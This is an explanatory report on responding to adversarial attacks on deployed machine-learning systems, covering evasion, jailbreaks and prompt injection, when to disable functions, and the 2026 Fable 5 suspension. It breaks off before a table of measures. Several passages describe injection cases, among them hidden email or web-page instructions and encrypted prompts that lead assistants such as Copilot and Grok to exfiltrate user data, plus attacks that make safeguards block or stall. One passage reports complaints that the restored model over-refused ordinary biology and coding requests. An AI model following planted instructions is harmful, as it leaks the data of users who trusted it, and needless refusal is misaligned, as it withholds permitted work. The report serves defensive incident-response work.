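# Responding to adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems: disabling functions, preserving attack samples and bringing in specialists

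## What counts as an adversarial attack on a deployed model, and what does responding to one involve?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In an adversarial attack on a deployed model, the attacker designs a file, image or piece of text (an adversarial input) that makes the model behave wrongly. The attacker does not need to break into the system, because the adversarial input arrives by the same route as any other input.

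Adversarial attacks affect classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, and language models, which produce text. Many companies now connect a language model to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser so that it can take actions, and call the result an agent. Security teams already have a routine for attacks on software, called incident response, but they need to know how much of it still works when the target is a model.

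### The attacks

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the altered input as one that stays close to the original but gets the prediction the attacker chose. The well-known cases come from computer vision, such as stop signs that a model reads as speed-limit signs. Researchers have also shown evasion against malware detectors, filters for malicious PDF files and network intrusion detectors. Unlike an altered picture, an altered malware file doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, but it must still run and do its damage. So the attacker might pad a malicious program with harmless material until the detector scores it as clean.

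A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user might get dangerous instructions from a model by asking for them as part of a short story.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream, with no reliable marking of which part has authority. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the model's interface, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and print its confidential configuration. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through a document, email or web page, and the person using the model may never see them. OWASP's *GenAI Incident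 Response Guide 1.0* (2025) includes a demonstration against Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web. Researchers hid instructions in a web page, and when the agent visited the page, it collected private data from the user's logged-in session and sent it to an outside site.

Usage of the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" varies. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines prompt injection broadly enough to include most jailbreaks but also lists jailbreaking separately. The distinction is useful to responders because it determines whom to suspect. The person who sends a jailbreak is the attacker, so blocking that account is a sensible early move. In an indirect injection, the account belongs to a bystander, and blocking it does not remove the malicious instructions from the web page.

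### What falls outside

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, and the resulting fault remains in the model wherever it is deployed. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the deployed model the same pattern to trigger an error. A responder may therefore mistake the first sign of a corrupted training set for an evasion attack.

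Model theft doesn't change the model's behaviour. The thief sends queries, often a great many, and uses the replies to reconstruct the model, and every reply may be correct. In an ordinary intrusion, someone who steals an administrator's key and swaps the model file has attacked the computers around the model, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to traditional cybersecurity. The distinction is less clear in practice. OWASP gives responders signs for telling an AI compromise from a conventional one, but it lists a model file that no longer matches its reference checksum under both. Checking the file is still worth doing early, because an adversarial input leaves it unchanged.

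A crime committed with a model that works as intended is not an attack on the model. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite business email and use it for phishing. In *AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from incidents in which misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes the harm. A malfunction can cause harm without an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot described a bereavement-fare policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer who had relied on it. Jailbreaks often involve both attack and misuse, since the attacker usually defeats a safeguard in order to misuse the model. The responder then has to repair the safeguard, which resembles the response to any other attack.

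### Two systems under attack

In one hypothetical case, a company screens every incoming file with a malware classifier. The model gives each file a score, and the surrounding software quarantines any file that scores above a threshold. An attacker alters a password-stealing program until it scores below the threshold, and the program reaches staff laptops.

A retailer might run a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming email, drafts replies and can fetch web links. It also searches a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents such as help articles and past customer cases, and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to look up another customer's case and then fetch a web address with the details written into it. Fetching that address sends the data to the attacker's server.

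Researchers at Aim Security showed something close to this in the laboratory with EchoLeak, a flaw they found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. According to OWASP, an email could make Copilot leak data from its context without the user clicking anything. The email read as instructions to a person rather than to an AI, which got it past the classifiers that screened for injections. The researchers then used a particular link format to get round Copilot's link redaction, and quirks in SharePoint and Teams to get round the rules on which outside sites a page may contact. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft has patched it, and no customer lost data.

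### The response cycle, step by step

NIST's 2012 incident-handling guide divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) reorganised it around six broader functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), on the grounds that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The underlying work has not changed much. A team still prepares, detects the incident, contains it, removes the cause, recovers and learns from what happened, but each step involves some assumption that does not hold for a machine-learning model.

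The ordinary logs that incident preparation relies on don't hold all the evidence. Microsoft pointed out in a 2026 post, *Incident response for AI*, that standard monitoring covers logins, network traffic, file changes and running processes. None of these contains the sentence that misdirected the support assistant. To protect privacy, operators also deliberately log few prompts, delete them early and remove identities. The retailer's mail server may still hold the attacker's email, but the full prompt, including the passages the search added, existed for a few seconds and is lost unless someone arranged beforehand to keep it. CoSAI wants teams to record prompts, replies, model versions, retrieved documents and tool calls, but acknowledges that limited resources will force them to choose which to record.

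Detection usually means looking for unauthorised activity, but an adversarial input is an authorised use of the system. Attacks on the malware classifier are harder to detect than attacks on the assistant, because a file that evades the classifier raises no alarm. The company finds out when another defence catches the password-stealing program at work. An attack on the assistant may produce odd outputs, a burst of complaints or a shift in the confidence scores of the filters around the model. Microsoft warns that many organisations do not collect such signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. Both models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so a single wrong answer proves little. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to declare an incident when events meet criteria that they set in advance. For a model, those criteria need to allow for its normal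 error rate.

Containment means stopping an attack from doing further harm before anyone has removed its cause. In an ordinary intrusion, the team isolates the infected laptop or locks the stolen account. The company with the malware classifier can isolate infected laptops too, but the classifier will still pass the same file tomorrow. The retailer has no infected machine to isolate. All its customers share one assistant, and anyone who has the attacker's text can send it from a new address. Speed also matters more, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Containment therefore tends to mean restricting what the model may receive or do. CoSAI lists measures by type of system, from emergency prompt filters to disabling an agent's tools.

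The comparison with ordinary software is weakest at eradication, the step of removing the cause. In ordinary software, responders expect to find a defect and patch it. Microsoft argues that the root cause in an AI system is a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and user inputs, rather than a line of code. That seems right for the malware classifier. Its code works as intended, but the boundary it learned between clean and malicious files puts this file on the wrong side. Retraining to move the boundary will move it for other files too.

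Engineers can partly address some attacks on a deployed model by patching the ordinary software around it. EchoLeak, an attack on an AI assistant, depended partly on link handling and web-security rules, which can be patched. OWASP describes a similar case involving MathGPT, a prototype that solved mathematics problems by having a language model write Python code and then running it. An attacker's prompt produced code that printed the system's secret settings, including an access key, because the developers had not isolated the running code well enough. Better isolation prevents that kind of leak even if the model still follows planted instructions. The model's own weakness is harder to remove. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on, and that most defences have only been shown to work in practice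 and may fail against a new technique.

Recovery normally means restoring a clean copy and confirming that it works. This does not fix the malware classifier, because the attacker did not alter the running copy and a clean one has the same weakness. The assistant may need cleaning if the system files incoming email among its past cases, because the attacker's text is then in the retrieval store, and a later search on a similar topic can feed it to the model again.

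Repairs to language models are also hard to confirm, because the models generally do not produce exactly the same output twice, even from identical input. One harmless result on re-running an attack therefore does not show that the repair worked. An injection that works one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. A malware classifier is easier to check because it will normally give the same file the same score, as long as nobody changes the model or its settings.

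The last step in responding to an attack is to learn from it. After a conventional attack, teams share indicators such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a hostile server so that others can block them. OWASP treats prompts as indicators too, but this helps only until the attacker rewords the prompt. Microsoft accepts block lists as an emergency measure but calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution". CoSAI recommends that teams use material from the incident in later training and report new techniques to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

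### How much carries over

Microsoft concludes that AI changes the conditions of incident response but that most of its fundamentals still hold. Someone must be in command, with clear authority more than deep technical knowledge. The team should stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Staff should feel safe raising an alarm early, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm, while delay can do a great deal. Those in charge should tell people plainly what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about it. Microsoft maintains in a companion guidance page, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, that these practices transfer "without modification".

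The changes it describes go beyond unpredictable outputs and sparse logs. Security teams classify incidents by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a model that gives dangerous instructions fits none of these categories well. Severity depends on context, so the same kind of error is serious in medical advice and trivial in a quiz. The investigation may narrow down the contributing causes without isolating one, and the response process has to be able to continue anyway. Responders may also spend days reading violent or exploitative material, which wears people down in a way that reading firewall logs does not.

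Because the final repair is slow, Microsoft works in stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs, applies filters and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases, which can number in the thousands, and widens the blocks, mostly by automated means. Changes to classifiers and models come after that, with no fixed deadline. A monitoring period follows each stage because no single test can confirm the repair. The guidance page uses the first stage as a test of readiness. A team should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the root cause.

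This is one company's account of its own practice, and Microsoft gives no incident counts or response times to support it. The one-hour and 24-hour marks are therefore targets, and the companion page refers readers to Microsoft products for much of the work. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, a competitor, holds a similar view. In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published, he called the four-phase cycle proven and added that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans. Microsoft's account also covers all kinds of AI incidents, including malfunctions. Its new categories of harm matter a good deal for jailbreaks but hardly at all for the malware classifier, where the harm is an infected laptop, a problem responders have known about for decades.

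### The guidance and its standing

A team can turn to three main documents for written guidance, none of which binds a private company. NIST Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson and colleagues, 2025) has the most official standing. NIST wrote it under its statutory duties for US federal information systems, and other organisations may use it voluntarily. It covers cybersecurity incidents in general and does not give steps for dealing with a misbehaving model. NIST left out detailed instructions on the grounds that they now change too often and differ too much between organisations for a fixed publication to keep up.

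The CoSAI framework, dated 27 October 2025, tries to supply them. CoSAI is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open and has more than 40 industry partners, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The framework carries the weight of an industry consensus. It follows NIST's cycle, adds AI-specific measures to each phase and includes playbooks for particular attacks.

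OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published its guide on 28 July 2025. A panel of experts wrote it for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. It also follows NIST's phases, and OWASP presents it as a complement to an organisation's existing processes.

Both supplements focus mostly on language models. OWASP covers only generative AI. CoSAI lists evasion as an incident type, but its response plan covers only language models, systems that use a retrieval store, and agents. The company with the malware classifier can use the general NIST cycle and a good taxonomy of attacks from Vassilev and colleagues, but has to work out much of the rest for itself.

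The US government's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to bring AI into incident-response standards. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether the existing guidance is sufficient and whether incidents involving AI differ from other incidents. They proposed two lines of work, one of which would update cybersecurity incident response for attacks on AI. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) discussed the possible contents of such an update in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

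### Why disabling, preserving and calling specialists depend on one another

Published advice differs on what to do first. Microsoft puts containment before investigation, while CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Nelson and colleagues treat this tension as normal and ask teams to weigh a quick recovery against the value of a thorough investigation in each case.

Suppose the retailer suspects that its assistant is leaking data. Turning off link fetching would stop the leak and leave the assistant answering customers. But staff can only choose this narrower step if they know that the data left through a link, which they learn from the saved prompt and the record of what the assistant fetched. Without those records, the safe choice is to shut down everything. If the shutdown also clears the assistant's memory of recent sessions, it destroys the evidence staff need to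 decide what they can safely turn back on. A specialist who understands the system could tell them what to copy before the shutdown, but may find nothing left to examine if called a day later. Under CoSAI's scheme, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out, so the two need to talk before the shutdown.

A wrong decision about the malware classifier could do more harm. If the company turns it off without a replacement, the malicious files it would have caught also get through. The company needs a fallback, perhaps last year's model or a set of fixed rules, and needs to test whether that fallback catches the altered file. The test requires a saved copy of the file and someone who knows how to run it.

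## When should the affected functionality be disabled?

A response team usually has to decide whether to disable the affected functionality before it knows whether an attack is under way. It may have only an alert, a complaint or an odd reply. The decision depends on how likely a real attack is and how much harm the attack and the shutdown would each cause.

### How sure responders need to be

When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 20 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other inputs will raise 19 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 2 per cent of its alerts will be true.

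Catching more attacks would hardly change this, because a detector that caught all 20 would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove about 900 false alerts, and roughly one alert in six would then be real.

Teams can also look for a second sign of an attack. Suppose this sign appears in 90 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. It will then appear in about 17 of the 19 true alerts and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so an alert with both signs is real about 63 per cent of the time.

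This arithmetic only works if the second sign is independent of the first. Two text filters trained on similar data will probably misjudge the same harmless emails, so their agreement adds little. For the retailer's support assistant, a better check is the record of what it fetched. An email that looks like an injection is weak evidence by itself, but it is close to proof if, seconds later, the assistant sends a request containing a customer's details to an unknown address. For the malware classifier, staff can run the suspect file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. A series of nearly identical files that score just under the quarantine threshold is also suspicious, because an attacker testing the classifier would produce such a series.

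Staff should also check for innocent explanations. A model update on the same morning, or a new product that customers describe in unusual words, can cause a burst of strange scores without an attacker.

### Weighing the outage against the attack

A simple rule is to disable a function when the loss that the shutdown can be expected to prevent per hour, p × f × L, is greater than the shutdown's cost per hour, C. Here p is the probability that the suspected attack is real, L is the loss per hour that a real attack would cause if nobody did anything, and f is the share of that loss the shutdown would prevent.

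For the support assistant, suppose that p is 0.3 and L is $40,000. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

| Measure | Share of loss prevented (f) | Expected saving per hour | Cost per hour (C) | Net result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable link fetching | 0.9 | $10,800 | $2,000 | $8,800 gained |
| Disable the whole assistant | 1.0 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 lost |

Disabling link fetching saves more than it costs. Disabling everything instead would save another $1,200 an hour but cost another $13,000, so it is not worthwhile.

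The rule also gives the level of certainty each measure needs. Disabling link fetching is worthwhile once p passes about 6 per cent, while the full shutdown needs 37.5 per cent. If the suspicion came from a single alert by a detector like the one above, which has a 2 per cent chance of being right, even disabling link fetching would not be worthwhile, but almost any corroboration would make it so.

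When there are several options, the team should choose the one with the best net result, not just any option that passes the test. For example, if p rose to 0.9, the full shutdown would save $36,000 an hour for $15,000 and easily pass, but disabling link fetching would leave the retailer more than $9,000 an hour better off than the shutdown would. The next section covers partial measures.

The estimate of f is the most likely to be wrong, because it depends on knowing how the attack works. Suppose the assistant can also leak data in the emails it sends, so disabling link fetching prevents only 20 per cent of the loss. At p = 0.9, disabling link fetching would then gain $5,200 an hour and the full shutdown $21,000.

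Turning off the malware classifier would not stop the altered file, which already gets past it, so f is zero. Automatic delivery is the function worth disabling. The company could hold incoming programs until a second scanner or a person has checked them, and C would be the cost of the delay.

### Where the calculation fails

An hourly average of harm doesn't show whether the harm can be undone. The retailer can switch link fetching back on in minutes, but it can't retrieve a customer's details once a stranger has them. When the possible harm is permanent and the outage is short, there is a good case for disabling the function first and checking whether the attack is real while it is off. For the worst cases, such as exposed medical records or a safeguard that no longer blocks help with weapons, a team can set a fixed trigger in advance that doesn't depend on C.

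Often nobody knows L, but the team can calculate how large it would have to be to justify each response. With p at 0.3, disabling link fetching is worthwhile if the attack would cost more than about $7,400 an hour, and a full shutdown is worthwhile above $50,000. Staff who can't estimate the loss precisely may still be able to say that a leak of customer records would cost more than $7,400.

The operator pays for the outage, but customers bear much of the loss from a leak. An operator that counts only its own losses will set L too low and keep the function running too long.

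Finally, the rule treats an hour of continued attack as pure loss, although a team can learn something from it.

### Watching the attacker or disconnecting at once

Security teams have long had to choose between cutting off an intruder immediately and letting the intrusion continue so they can study it. They do better to agree on a policy before an incident, because the choice involves lawyers and managers as well as engineers and is hard to make while an intruder is stealing data.

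A team that watches the attack before disconnecting may find out which accounts and systems it has reached, what the attacker wants and whether he has a second way in. The team also collects more attack samples. Disconnecting ends the loss sooner, but it may alert the attacker, who can then come back with a different method while the team is still working out how far the first attack reached.

Watching the attacker is less attractive when the target is a model. An attacker testing a malware classifier learns from each result, so the team may be helping to improve the file it is studying. Waiting also gains little if the team has already saved the prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, which is one reason to copy evidence before containment. In an indirect injection, there may be nobody to observe, because the attacker can plant text in a web page and leave it there for months.

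In the retailer's case, each hour of watching the attack costs an expected $12,000, and most of that loss falls on customers who have not agreed to the risk. Watching would be hard to defend unless the team could first stop the data from leaving. For example, the team could redirect the assistant's link requests to its own server, which would record what the attacker was trying to obtain without giving him anything. The malware classifier's owner, by contrast, can study the file on an isolated machine without exposing any staff laptops.

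### Can attackers cause the outage themselves?

One objection to easy shut-offs is that attackers could trigger them deliberately. Someone who can't steal the retailer's data might still make the assistant look compromised so that the retailer takes it offline.

Attackers can make automatic safeguards block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short strings of text that have this effect. They added the strings to ordinary questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems and counted how many the safeguard rejected. With full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, an input classifier from Meta, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked over 97 per cent of requests. Without that knowledge, they still blocked about 85 per cent when they placed the string at the start or end of the request.

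The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that refuses harmful requests itself. The attack blocked 12 to 15.5 per cent of requests, and strings built for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o less than 1 per cent of the time. The attacker must also either insert text into other people's prompts, for example by tampering with the templates in their software, or corrupt the model's training data. In the retailer's case, a hostile email would normally get only itself blocked, unless it reached other customers' prompts through the retrieval store.

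Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against this attack. Both made it less successful, but they also left the safeguard catching fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe prompts.

An attacker can also slow a safeguard until it is useless. Many agents now have a second language model that checks each action before the agent takes it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that imitated the checker's safety analysis, so that it reasoned at great length before reaching a verdict. Delays grew by up to 148 times in a system of several cooperating agents, and a single poisoned document could delay every agent that shared the checker. More capable checkers sometimes took even longer, because they followed the planted structure more closely.

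The obvious remedy is a time limit, which requires the operator to decide what the agent does when time runs out. If the agent goes ahead without a verdict (failing open), the attacker has got past the safeguard, and if it stops (failing closed), the attacker has caused an outage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a time limit only moves the problem, but an operator can choose differently for each function. The retailer could have link fetching fail closed, since losing it would do little harm, and let the assistant keep drafting replies that a person reads before they are sent.

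Both papers test automatic blocking and delay. Neither tests whether an attacker can fool a response team into shutting down a service, so the objection to automatic shut-offs is well supported, but the objection to shut-offs that people control has little support. The objection is a reason to keep automatic action small, such as blocking one request or one account, and to require evidence that is hard to fake before a larger shutdown. Narrow measures also give an attacker less to gain. If an attacker provokes the retailer into disabling link fetching, the retailer loses $2,000 an hour, compared with $15,000 if it disables the whole assistant.

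### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two newest language models over a reported jailbreak. Researchers had demonstrated a bypass, but nobody had reported an actual attack. Anthropic complied with the order although it disagreed, so the shutdown was not the operator's own choice. The case shows that two parties can accept that a bypass works and still disagree sharply about how much it matters.

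Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable was for general use and had classifiers to block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small failure would be unlikely to release anything dangerous.

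Within days, Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials asked him to take them to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

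Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

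The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Herrera and Nolan explain that US officials treat giving a model to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required government approval for any such access and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

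Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, independent developer Willison (2026) describes a script that recorded the cutoff by sending Fable a short message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived. The error message directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so customers had a fallback but almost no time to prepare for it.

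#### The disagreement

Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked, but argued that it was narrow and gave attackers very little. In its first statement, it said that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. On 30 June, it reported that in later tests several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

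In the rule above, p was 1 because everybody agreed that the bypass was real. Anthropic argued that f was close to zero. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, disabling Fable prevents hardly any harm, but the outage affects a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but it had some outside support. The company showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. Kahn (2026) reported that she thought the bypass was easy to carry out but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

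The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A news article republished by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office reported that the department had invoked its power over technology that a foreign military or spy agency might obtain, and had offered no official explanation. The strongest claims came from unnamed officials. In describing their concerns, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That contradicts Anthropic's test results. If it were true, L would be very large and other models would be no substitute.

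Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. There was also older distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the suspension.

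Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions from Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for the assessment work. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

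An outsider can't settle the technical dispute without seeing the government's evaluation. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and anyone with access to the same models and the Amazon report could test it. But if a simple prompt gets past one narrow part of a safeguard, officials could reasonably worry that someone will soon find a general bypass. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a general bypass of Fable and had not found one.

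#### The fix and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. A high block rate for one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier will block the next one, a problem covered in the later section on testing repairs.

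The models returned in stages. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the export controls had been lifted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the same news, relying on the company's statement. S&P Global later called the reversal partial. Fable came back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it had gone offline. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

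Disabling a function would not have satisfied the directive, which restricted who could use the models regardless of function. Otherwise, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and left the rest of Fable running.

Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for severity on the first criterion. It would probably score higher on the last two, since it was simple and the press soon described it. The scale could help a team estimate f and L, but it doesn't yet include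 a threshold for switching a model off. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity.

### A flaw that stayed open

Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, found that an ordinary request to summarise a web page could make Grok, xAI's assistant, send the user's data to an attacker. The page contained encrypted instructions that Grok's safeguards could not process. Grok decrypted them with its own code-running tool and then treated the result as trustworthy. The user did not have to click on anything. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) lists the data at risk as the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history.

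Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* says that xAI acknowledged the report but did not respond further, and that the attack still worked shortly before publication. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data, 11 weeks after Adversa's report. Arntz wrote on 25 August that the researchers were withholding full details because xAI had not acted.

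These articles rest largely on Adversa's account, and xAI may have been working on a repair without saying so. As with Fable, researchers had demonstrated the flaw rather than caught someone using it to steal data. Even so, the case for a partial shutdown looks stronger than it did for Fable, because a leaked conversation is private information that the attacker couldn't get from another model, and the leak can't be undone. The function to restrict also seems fairly clear. While it looked for a better repair, xAI could have stopped Grok from running code on material from web pages, or from sending requests to addresses built from a user's data. That would have made Grok less useful for some people, at xAI's expense, but it is the users who are harmed by a leak.

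The speed of the two responses had little to do with the severity of the flaws. Anthropic faced a government order with penalties, while xAI had a security firm's report that it could leave unanswered.

### Who has the authority to disable

An organisation's response plan should name, for each function, a person who can disable it and a deputy for nights and holidays. Junior staff can be authorised to take cheap, reversible measures. The retailer might let any engineer on duty turn off link fetching but require the incident commander to approve a full shutdown. If the engineer has to wake an executive first, the delay costs the company money at a rate of p × f × L.

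In the Fable dispute, an administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Whichever account is right, a company with a 90-minute deadline shouldn't let everything depend on one person's approval.

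Authority also depends on who controls the model. The retailer is a deployer, which means it runs a model in its own product. It probably rents that model from a provider, the company that developed it. The retailer can cut the assistant's tools or take it off the website, but it can't withdraw the model from other customers or repair its training. The provider can do both, and can also remove the model without the retailer's consent. Businesses that had built on Fable lost access to it this way on a Friday evening. A deployer therefore needs a fallback for the provider's shutdowns as well as its own.

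Governments may hold a third kind of authority, though its limits in the United States are uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export powers for AI systems that the public reaches over the internet. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluation and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards government-wide standards, as Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic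 LLMs a step toward industry standards*. For now, companies can't look up what kind of jailbreak would lead to another order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality, which might make a future suspension narrower.

### Duties to suspend under the EU AI Act

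The European Union's AI Act makes such duties law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

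Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may create such a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A reason to believe is enough to trigger both the provider's and the deployer's duties, so neither may wait for proof.

A successful attack can trigger Article 20 because the Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act does not demand perfect resistance, so a provider would have to judge whether one successful attack shows that the system falls short of the standard or only that no defence is complete. Anthropic had much the same argument with the US government.

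Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

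Most support assistants and malware classifiers will fall outside these duties even then, but a hiring tool would be covered. Suppose an applicant hides instructions in a CV and the tool moves him to the top of the list. From December 2027, an employer who discovered this and had reason to think the tool was treating other applicants unfairly would have to stop using it and report the problem, whatever the outage cost.

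## What can be switched off without taking down the whole system?

A team can usually turn off one part of a support assistant or malware filter and leave the rest running. Disabling more of the system stops more attacks, including some the team doesn't yet understand, but it also takes more away from users.

### From one blocked input to a closed service

The table lists eight measures for the retailer's support assistant, roughly from narrowest to widest.

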